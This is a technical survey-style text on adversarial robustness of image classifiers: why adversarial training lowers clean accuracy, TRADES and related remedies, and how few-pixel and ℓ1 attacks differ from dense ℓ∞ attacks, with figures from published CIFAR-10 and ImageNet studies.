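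Whether PGD training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network of Zou and colleagues had 0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and their PGD-trained network had 46.63 percent. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the PGD-trained network is the better choice only when more than about 21 percent of inputs are attacks. Few systems are attacked nearly that often. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which mostly meets ordinary street signs, and warn that its designers might give up robustness altogether if it lowers accuracy. PGD training is easier to justify when an attacker can cause mistakes that do far more harm than ordinary ones.

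### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable and built a mathematical model in which it is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

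Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the reliable feature. Using the weak features therefore improves accuracy in ordinary training. But an attacker who may move every feature by 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.87 percent of the time. The reliable feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

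No classifier can avoid this problem in the model. Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ. Call an input "consistent" if its weak features come from the distribution of the class that x₁ indicates, and "mixed" if they come from the opposite class's distribution. Let u and v be the rates, on consistent and mixed inputs respectively, at which the classifier predicts the class opposite to the one the weak features come from, averaged over the two classes.

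On clean data the weak features always come from the true class, and a share p of the inputs is consistent. The classifier is wrong exactly when it contradicts the weak features:

clean error = pu + (1 − p)v ≤ δ

An attack of size 2η gives the weak features the distribution of the wrong class. Now a share p of the inputs is mixed, and the classifier is right only when it contradicts the weak features:

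accuracy under this attack = pv + (1 − p)u

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pv + p²u/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p is at least one half. Therefore:

robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

If the reliable feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95 percent clean accuracy and 95 percent robust accuracy.

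The bound holds even with unlimited training data, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold for photographs. The reliable feature must be imperfect, since a perfect robust classifier exists when p = 1. The attacker must be able to reverse all the weak features at once, and the input must contain nothing else that could correct the reliable feature's mistakes. These assumptions by themselves rule out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that people, who might seem to be such classifiers, do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features that networks use.

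The researchers looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label. Adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation, and the sum of the absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. The researchers then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and found that adding more weakly correlated ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results fit the model well, but a linear classifier on two digits is weak evidence about deep networks that classify photographs.

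*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. By its fitted formula, as accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, the ℓ∞ distance of the attacks falls from 0.046 to 0.016. Because the comparison is between different architectures, it does not measure how much PGD training lowers clean accuracy, though it is sometimes taken as further evidence of a trade-off. Among the robust ImageNet networks of 2019 to 2023, clean and robust accuracy mostly rose together.

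### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which a robust classifier exists but takes many more examples to learn. The two classes have means θ and −θ, where θ has d entries of about size 1. Each feature has random noise whose standard deviation σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy. Reaching 99 percent robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small. No learning algorithm can do much better, because robust accuracy is close to chance with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples (up to a constant).

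This number can be derived from the simplest learning method, which multiplies each of n training inputs by its label and uses the average as the weights. Each weight then equals the true mean plus an error of about σ/√n. On a clean input, these errors mostly cancel across the d features, and the score is about d. An attacker can make the errors add up by moving each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. When the errors are much larger than the true means, this lowers the score by roughly εdσ/√n. The classifier still classifies the input correctly if that drop is less than d, so n must be larger than about ε²σ². Because σ² is proportional to √d, the required n also grows in proportion to √d for a fixed ε.

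For a CIFAR-10 image √d is 55, and for a 224 by 224 image it is 388, so at the same ε the larger image would need about seven times as many examples. Real pixels are not independent, so this comparison shows only how the requirement grows with image size and can't predict how many images a network needs.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every feature is −1 or +1, linear classifiers still need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1 needs only one example. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned a similar thresholding. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that a wide network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training pictures but only 47 percent of the attacked test pictures.

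A shortage of training examples explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the drop in clean accuracy. A learner with too few examples to become robust could still classify clean inputs well, so PGD training must lower clean accuracy for some other reason.

### How far apart the classes are

If a cat picture and a dog picture were less than 2ε apart, some altered picture would lie within the budget of both, and no classifier could get it right in both cases. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes:

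| Dataset | Closest test and training picture | Closest pair of training pictures | Twice the budget (2ε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance exceeds 2ε. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair differs by 54 out of 255 levels in at least one pixel value, while an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

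Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are separated. Suppose pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each picture to the class whose nearest member is closest. If a cat picture is changed by less than r, it is less than r from the original cat picture and more than r from every picture of another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. If the measured distances are representative, r is about 0.106 on CIFAR-10, more than three times the usual budget.

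This proof requires the set of all possible cat pictures, and anyone who had that set would already have solved the classification problem. Finding the nearest of 5,000 training cats instead has no such guarantee. The measured distances are also weaker evidence of separation than they seem. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any of 3,072 values, so two separately taken pictures will usually be far apart even if they look alike. In the 2024 human study of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, changes of 8/255 altered what some of the pictures appeared to show. The pictures in a dataset can therefore be well separated even when the full classes are not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the underlying classes are separated, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

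The training results are stronger evidence that robustness and clean accuracy need not conflict on most pictures. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84 percent of the clean training pictures correctly but only 83.51 percent of the clean test pictures. With ordinary training, the figures were 100 and 93.81 percent. The PGD-trained network could therefore fit clean pictures, but it generalized less well to new ones.

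The researchers tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85 to 94.10 percent, and its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 54.37 to 62.41 percent. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network only to 85.20 percent and slightly lowered its robustness. Poor generalisation describes the problem on CIFAR-10 well, but dropout did not fix most of it.

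### How correctly labelled pictures can make a network worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain why PGD training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists. They use linear regression without noise, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit all the data exactly. In this setting, adding examples with correct targets can make the learner's predictions worse.

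For example, suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 2), so only the first weight is wrong, by 1. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by 0.5.

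Whether the extra example helps depends on which features vary most in new inputs. If the first two features average zero, vary independently and have a variance of 1 each, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second feature has a variance of 10 instead, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. The extra example is correct, but there is too little data to determine the weights, and preferring small weights leads to a poor fit. Once the examples cover every direction, only the true weights fit, and the increase in error disappears.

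The altered pictures in PGD training act as extra training examples. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the clean-accuracy gap between PGD and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few examples, especially on MNIST, and that the loss appeared only as the training set grew. Adversarial training may be useful data augmentation when even an ordinary network has too little to learn from. The loss in clean accuracy may then peak and shrink as the training set grows, but neither set of experiments shows that it would reach zero.

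As a remedy, Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training, which, like the method of Carmon and colleagues, adds pictures labelled by an ordinary network. Those labels help keep the robust network's predictions accurate on clean inputs. They prove that, in their regression model, this method removes the loss on clean inputs entirely. On CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, especially when labelled pictures were scarce. The additional pictures appear to be essential, since a version that Yang and colleagues tested using only labelled data reached 83.87 percent clean accuracy, barely above the 83.51 percent of PGD training.

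### Which explanations can be true together

| Explanation | Does an accurate robust classifier exist? | Would enough data remove the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsipras and colleagues: the accurate features are fragile | No | No |
| Schmidt and colleagues: robustness needs more examples | Yes, for small ε | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues: current training generalises poorly | Yes, if the classes are separated | Perhaps, and so might better training |
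| Raghunathan and colleagues: limited data misleads training | Yes | Yes |

The last three explanations are compatible. Robustness may need more data than a dataset contains, and a network trained on too little data may then lose clean accuracy and generalise poorly. The explanation of Tsipras and colleagues conflicts with these three over what photographs are like, not over whether the proofs are correct. Yang and colleagues object that the normal distributions in the 2018 model extend without limit, so its classes always overlap, while real image classes appear not to. Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that avoids this objection and is compatible with all the other explanations. They say that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when training removes those features.

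The explanations based on limited data fit the evidence better for most of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. PGD training barely lowers accuracy on clean training pictures, and training on generated pictures raises both clean and robust accuracy. Some of the loss may still be unavoidable, because a few pictures are so ambiguous that an allowed change alters what they show.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to let the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. A classifier fails on a picture under attack either because it gets the unaltered picture wrong, or because it gets that picture right and an allowed change carries it across the decision boundary. They call the share of pictures in the second case the boundary error:

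robust error = clean error + boundary error

On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network of Zou and colleagues had a clean error of 18.67 percent, compared with 6.51 percent for their ordinary network. Its boundary error was 34.70 percent, compared with 93.49 percent for the ordinary network.

Both errors in this equation could be zero, so it does not prove that a trade-off exists. Zhang and colleagues give an example where they cannot both be zero. It divides a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The classifier with no clean errors is wrong on every point under attack, because the attack can always move the point into a strip with the other label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

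Both errors are counts, which give training no useful gradient, so the method replaces them with smooth losses. With two classes, the sign of a score f(x) gives the answer, and the classifier is wrong when f(x)y is negative. A loss φ that falls as f(x)y rises can stand in for the clean error. A picture is within reach of the boundary when some allowed x′ has a score with the opposite sign, which makes f(x)f(x′) negative. If φ is at least 1 at zero, the maximum of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is then at least 1 for any positive λ, so its average can never be smaller than the boundary error. This leads to the bound:

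R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + E[max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)]

R_rob is the robust error, R*_nat is the lowest possible clean error, R_φ is the average loss on clean inputs, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The increasing function ψ depends on φ. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this form holds for every distribution, though a tighter one may hold for a particular distribution.

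For more than two classes they adapt the bound heuristically. The practical loss is:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here L is cross-entropy, β is 1/λ, and D measures how much the prediction changes under attack. Common implementations use the Kullback-Leibler divergence for D, which is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the clean picture and 0.5 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.357 and the divergence is 0.082, so the total is 0.439 with β at 1 and 0.850 with β at 6. PGD training would use only the cross-entropy on the attacked picture, which is 0.693.

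The inner attack uses PGD to change the network's prediction rather than to raise the loss on the correct label. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the picture, because the divergence D has zero gradient at the original. D does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD:

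| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

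TRADES can also improve on PGD training in both clean and robust accuracy. With a wide ResNet and β at 1, it reached 88.64 percent clean accuracy and 49.14 percent under PGD, compared with 87.30 and 47.04 for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With β at 6, the figures were 84.92 and 56.61. Under AutoAttack, though, the network with β at 6 was no more robust than one from PGD training with early stopping, so part of its original advantage may have come from stopping training at a better time. Raising β is expected to lower clean accuracy, but when Yang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 3, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.96 to 85.55 percent, and robust accuracy rose too.

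### Other ways to keep clean accuracy

Training with a smaller budget preserves clean accuracy but protects only against smaller changes. A trainer can also set a separate budget for each picture, with a small ε for pictures near another class and a larger ε for the rest. This avoids training the network to keep the same label when an allowed change might alter the picture's subject, but it provides less protection for the pictures that are easiest to attack.

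Another simple way to raise clean accuracy is to include clean pictures in each batch, but this lowers robust accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on half clean and half attacked pictures at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57 to 84.72 percent and robust accuracy fell from 41.93 to 37.56 percent.

A mixed classifier averages the probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one, with weights 1 − α and α. In the worst case, an attack makes the ordinary network fully confident in a wrong class. The mixture is still guaranteed to choose the correct class if the robust network's margin, its probability for the correct class minus that for the runner-up, exceeds (1 − α)/α. With α at 0.6, the margin must exceed 0.67.

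Robust networks rarely have such large margins. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks are only 60 to 70 percent confident on the CIFAR-10 test pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often above 95 percent. If a robust network gives three classes probabilities of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15, its margin is 0.45. Tripling its logits changes the probabilities to about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and the margin to 0.93. The robust network still predicts the same class, but its prediction can now override the ordinary network's when the two are combined. This preserves clean accuracy only if the robust network is less confident when it is wrong, so that the ordinary network's prediction can override it. Scaling up logits also makes robustness harder to test, because it can shrink gradients and make a weak attack fail.

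Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". A teacher's output of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog tells the student that the picture looks somewhat like a dog, which the label "cat" does not. Zou and colleagues distilled a robust ResNet-56 into a ResNet-18, using the teacher's probabilities for both clean and attacked pictures:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
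| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 81.33% | 46.63% |
| Earlier distillation method (ARD) | 84.01% | 45.78% |
| DARD | 83.56% | 47.75% |
| TDARD, a variant of DARD | 85.88% | 42.58% |

DARD improves on PGD training by 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.1 points of robust accuracy. It is still 9.9 points less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary network, and among the robust networks, the variant with the best clean accuracy is the least robust. The trade-off therefore remains, although the paper claims that DARD eliminates it.

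Liu and colleagues describe two other methods, LBGAT and HAT, which use an ordinary network's predictions on clean pictures to guide the robust network's predictions on attacked ones during adversarial training. They consider an older method too strict because it penalises any difference between clean and attacked logits. They propose a penalty that compares the logits' relative sizes instead, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 can become 2, 1 and 0.5 without a large penalty. In their small artificial example, the new penalty raised robustness without the loss of clean accuracy seen under the older one.

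### Whether the gap is closing

The basic recipe for PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly the same amount in the 2018 experiments (12.6 points) as in those of 2025 (12.2 points). Wang and colleagues report that training normally before switching to PGD gives better clean accuracy for the same number of epochs and similar robustness, but this variant of the basic recipe still has lower clean accuracy than normal training.

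The leading networks have improved much more. Splitting their RobustBench results (and the published result for the 2025 vision transformer) into clean error and boundary error shows where the improvement came from:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training, 2017 | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
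| WideResNet with generated images, 2023 | 6.75% | 22.56% | 29.31% |
| Scaling-law network, 2024 | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |
| Vision transformer, 2025 | 4.24% | 20.79% | 25.03% |

TRADES reduced the boundary error but increased the clean error. Larger networks and training on generated images then reduced both. Between 2024 and 2025, robust accuracy improved only because the clean error fell, while the boundary error rose slightly.

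The 2025 transformer is more accurate on clean pictures than any of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the matched pairs, but it is also far larger and was trained on generated pictures. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same data, might well be more accurate still. Without that comparison, we don't know how much clean accuracy the transformer lost in becoming robust.

The remaining boundary error may be harder to remove. Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that even the most robust networks they studied confidently assign to each class a vast range of images that people would not put there. The few classes that came close to human perception were those to which the networks assigned the narrowest range of images.

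### Uneven losses between classes

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between classes. A network with 95 percent clean accuracy on five classes and 67 percent on the other five has an overall accuracy of 81 percent, about the same as a typical PGD-trained ResNet-18. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites research that found differences between classes in both the accuracy and the robustness of adversarially trained networks. It also cites a study showing that adversarial training can itself produce severe differences between groups of data.

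One likely reason is that some classes resemble each other more than others. Telling two breeds of dog apart depends on fine details that a small change can alter, but those details aren't needed to tell an aeroplane from a frog. A network that must ignore small changes will then lose the most accuracy on similar classes. This would also help explain why clean accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, which has many closely related classes, than on CIFAR-10.

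*A.I. Robustness* found that adjusting the class weights in the loss during training, to help the weaker classes, lowered overall performance. Liu and colleagues describe another approach, CFA, which chooses training settings separately for each class to improve both overall robustness and fairness between classes. Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter goal, preserving accuracy on every class separately. Otherwise, a rare class can lose most of its accuracy with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

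## What changes when the attacker may alter only a few pixels

A network that resists faint changes across a whole picture can still fail when an attacker recolours 20 pixels. That is only about 2 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture, but the attacker can choose which pixels to change and give each one any colour. The set of allowed changes therefore differs in both size and shape from the set of faint changes to the whole picture, and PGD works poorly with both differences.

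### Where such attacks could occur

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks altering every pixel slightly are unrealistic. They see few-pixel attacks as a test of how a classifier handles failed pixels or large local changes, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen.

Failed pixels fit the threat model best because they are few, scattered and often extreme in colour, but the fit is still loose. The budget is a limit on changed pixels in the classifier's input, and a camera pointed at a faulty display may spread one broken pixel over several input pixels or blend it into its neighbours. Faults also occur at random positions, while the attacker in the threat model can choose the worst ones, so robust accuracy understates how well a network copes with ordinary faults.

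Stickers and dirt fit the few-pixel threat model less well, since they cover connected areas. A sticker a tenth as wide and high as a 224 by 224 picture covers about 500 pixels, more than twice the 200 that Zhong and Liu allow on ImageNet-100. But an attacker with a sticker can't scatter those pixels over the picture. Threat models for patches describe this case better.

A limit on the number of changes also suits attacks on tabular data and malware detectors. A loan applicant might greatly misstate two entries on a form but be unable to change the rest. However, the entries often depend on each other, and some can change in only one direction. For example, a malware author can usually add an unused function to a program, but removing a function may break it. Image experiments include none of these restrictions, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well such systems resist attack.

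### A budget made of separate pieces

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are convex, so the midpoint of two allowed changes is always allowed. An ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of altered pixels, is not convex. If the limit is 20 pixels and two changes each alter 20 pixels with none in common, their midpoint alters 40 pixels by half as much and exceeds the limit.

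If a picture had only two pixels and the attacker could change only one, the allowed changes would form a cross, with one axis for each pixel. When the attacker may change 20 pixels of a full picture, the set of allowed changes has one piece for every choice of 20 pixels. Within a piece, the attacker may set those pixels to any valid colour, so the constraints are simple and convex. Choosing the piece is hard because a CIFAR-10 picture offers about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 of its 1,024 pixels.

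Croce and Hein showed that the exact projection PGD needs for this budget is easy to compute. If all values are already in the valid range, it keeps the k pixels with the largest squared change and restores the others. But projecting after every step can keep PGD from switching to more damaging pixels. Suppose k is 20, 20 grey-level pixels have each changed by 0.8, and a gradient step changes a more damaging pixel by 0.1. The projection restores the new pixel because its change is the smallest of the 21. The next step starts from the same place, so the more damaging pixel may never be included.

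Larger steps can bring in new pixels, but the projection then discards most of each step, and what is left may no longer follow the gradient. Zhong and Liu blame this for the gradient masking they found across few-pixel attacks. By contrast, PGD within a dense budget can move gradually from any allowed change to any other.

### How far each attacker can go

Each budget limits one measure of a change and leaves the others to follow. These are the largest values that a change to a CIFAR-10 picture can reach under each budget, if the picture's own colours leave enough room:

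| Budget | Largest ℓ∞ | Largest ℓ2 | Largest ℓ1 | Most pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 96 | 1,024 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 | 1,024 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 12 | 1,024 |
| ℓ0, 20 pixels | 1 | 7.7 | 60 | 20 |

Changing a single pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 1.73, almost the same as changing every value in the picture by 8/255. Changing 20 pixels this way has a length of 7.7, more than fifteen times the ℓ2 budget. Few pictures are pure black or white, but even in a uniformly mid-grey picture, where each value can move by only 0.5, changing 20 pixels can reach a length of 3.9.

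The ℓ1 column gives the opposite order for the ℓ∞ and few-pixel budgets, so neither of these two contains the other.

### One pixel is not a small step

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gave the input (0.50, 0.50) a score of 0.5, and the dense attack with ε = 0.1 could lower that only to 0.2. An attacker who may change only one feature, but to any value between 0 and 1, can set the first feature to 0, which lowers the score to −0.5 and causes the classifier to misclassify the input.

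The weight update from PGD training did not fix this. It changed the weights to about (2.18, −0.73), which reduced the sum of their absolute values and therefore the damage from the dense attack. But the larger weight grew, so setting the first feature to 0 now lowers the score by 1.09 instead of 1. The clean score rose by more than the damage did, so the attacked score rose from −0.5 to about −0.37, but it is still negative, so the input is still misclassified.

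For a linear classifier the best few-pixel attack is easy to find. The attacker works out how far each pixel can lower the score, sorts the pixels, and takes the top k. A deep network is harder to attack because its gradient describes only tiny changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) expresses this as a bound. Let the margin be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If changing one pixel by v should change the margin by g·v according to the gradient, then

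|actual change − g·v| ≤ λC/2

Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ limits how fast the gradient can vary as that pixel changes. A typical dense PGD step moves the pixel by only 2/255 per channel. Compared with a full change, this makes the predicted effect about 128 times smaller, but the bound on the prediction's error about 16,000 times smaller. The gradient is therefore much more reliable for short steps, and a few-pixel attacker loses that advantage by making full changes at once.

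The paper tested how much this matters by interrupting a few-pixel search and trying every remaining pixel at the colour the gradient indicated. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the gradient predicted the effect of changing one pixel poorly, with a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 between predicted and actual changes in the margin. However, pairs of pixels hardly interfered with each other. The effect of adding one pixel and dropping another was close to the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 or more.

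### The ℓ1 limit as a convex substitute

An obvious remedy is to replace the ℓ0 budget with a similar convex one. If an input has two values and the attacker may change only one of them, by at most 1 in either direction, the allowed changes form a cross. Joining the cross's four tips gives a diamond, which is the ℓ1 budget |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ 1 and the smallest convex set that contains the cross. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes the ℓ1 budget as the tightest convex hull of the ℓ0 budget.

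The match depends on the size of the budget, though. The customary ℓ1 budget of 12 would have to grow to 60 to cover every possible change to 20 colour pixels. That would also allow strong dense attacks, such as changing every value in the picture by nearly 5 of the 255 levels.

PGD also needs adjusting for an ℓ1 limit, which restricts only the total change. The best step for a given gradient then puts the whole change into the single value with the largest gradient, so an attack that takes this step updates one value at a time. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found this highly inefficient in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Their alternative, SLIDE, changes a fixed share of the values in each step, selecting those with the largest gradients. The default share is 1 percent, or about 31 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

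*Mind the box* gives a better reason for moving several values. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so no single value can use up a budget of 12. The best step pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, until the budget is used up. If pixel values are uniformly random, this step changes more than 24 values on average, but the best number depends on the picture.

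SLIDE's projection also leaves some of the budget unused, because it enforces the ℓ1 limit first and the valid range afterwards. Suppose the budget is 0.6, the original values are 0.9 and 0.5, and a step tries to raise both by 0.5. Enforcing the ℓ1 limit cuts each increase to 0.3. The first value can rise by only 0.1 before reaching 1, so the final change is (0.1, 0.3), which leaves a third of the budget unused. The exact projection enforces both limits together and gives (0.1, 0.5).

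Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD combines the exact projection with a varying number of values changed per step. It starts by changing a fifth of all values in each step, then adjusts that number based on how many values the best perturbation so far has altered. A stronger version spends the first 60 percent of its steps with a budget three times, then twice, the real limit, before shrinking the perturbation to fit that limit. With a budget of 12 and 100 steps, SLIDE reduced one ℓ2-trained network's accuracy to 32.3 percent, while ℓ1-APGD reduced it to 27.1 percent.

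The choice of attack mattered even more in training. Croce and Hein cite a network trained with ordinary ℓ1 PGD that kept less than 8 percent accuracy at a budget of 12. Their own network, trained with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD, kept about 60 percent. They suspect that ordinary ℓ1 PGD changes nearly the same number of values in every example, so the network learns to resist only examples of that kind.

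### Why ℓ1 attacks need not be sparse

An ℓ1 limit restricts the total change but lets the attacker spread it over any number of pixels. In practice, ℓ1 attacks tend to find fairly concentrated changes, but Duhme and colleagues point out that ℓ1-APGD's designers never checked its sparsity with an independent measure.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped how far any single value could move. They then ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and a third attack under increasingly tight caps, on networks with ordinary training.

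In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack kept at least 95 percent of its original success under some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any one value. With the tightest such cap in each case, the attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their success. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80 percent, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. That number is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals 10 when ten values change equally and falls if one of them dominates. For example, a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate of ℓ1-APGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 only from 96.0 to 92.7 percent. Under that cap, using the full ℓ1 budget of 4 requires changing at least 64 values.

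The researchers chose each cap to keep at least 95 percent, which makes the median of 97 percent less impressive. Ordinary networks are also easy to fool with many kinds of small change, and the results varied more on adversarially trained networks. Still, the experiment shows that an ℓ1 attack can succeed without concentrating its changes on a few pixels. Training against ℓ1 attacks may therefore partly teach a network to resist changes that a few-pixel attacker could never make.

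### How other kinds of training carry over

Zhong and Liu tested ten published CIFAR-10 networks whose training had used ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, plus one with ordinary training. Their test was Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of few-pixel attacks, at three budgets:

| Training | Networks | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
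| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |

Every kind of adversarial training helped a little, and ℓ1 training helped most at 20 pixels. But even the ℓ1-trained networks failed on about five pictures in six. *Mind the box* reports the same order in its ℓ1 tests, with much larger gaps. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, accuracy was 4.9 percent for an ℓ∞-trained network and 26.9 percent for an ℓ2-trained network from the same developers, compared with 60.3 percent for the ℓ1-trained network.

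Earlier tests had found little benefit from ℓ∞ training. *SparseFool* (2018) concluded that it did not significantly improve robustness to sparse changes. In 2019, Croce and Hein tested the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. An attack that tried many combinations of black and white pixels, changing up to 15 of them, reduced its accuracy to 0, compared with 9.2 percent for an ordinary network. This is probably because the thresholding that the PGD-trained network had learned erases faint changes but lets a fully inked pixel through.

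### What explains the order

Zhong and Liu suggest that ℓ1 training does best because its budget is the closest convex relaxation of the ℓ0 one. Looking at what each attack can do to a linear score makes this more concrete, and also suggests why ℓ2 training often beats ℓ∞ training. Suppose one classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01. Another has weights of 0.1 on the 60 values of 20 pixels, and about 0.0082 everywhere else. In both cases the absolute weights add up to 30.72. If every value has room to move across its full range, each attack can lower the score by this much:

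| Attack | Even weights | Concentrated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| ℓ0, 20 pixels | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Concentrating a classifier's weights on fewer pixels makes the few-pixel attack ten times as damaging. ℓ∞ training does not discourage this, because the ℓ∞ attack does equal damage whether the weights are concentrated or spread out. ℓ2 training discourages it somewhat, and ℓ1 training discourages it strongly.

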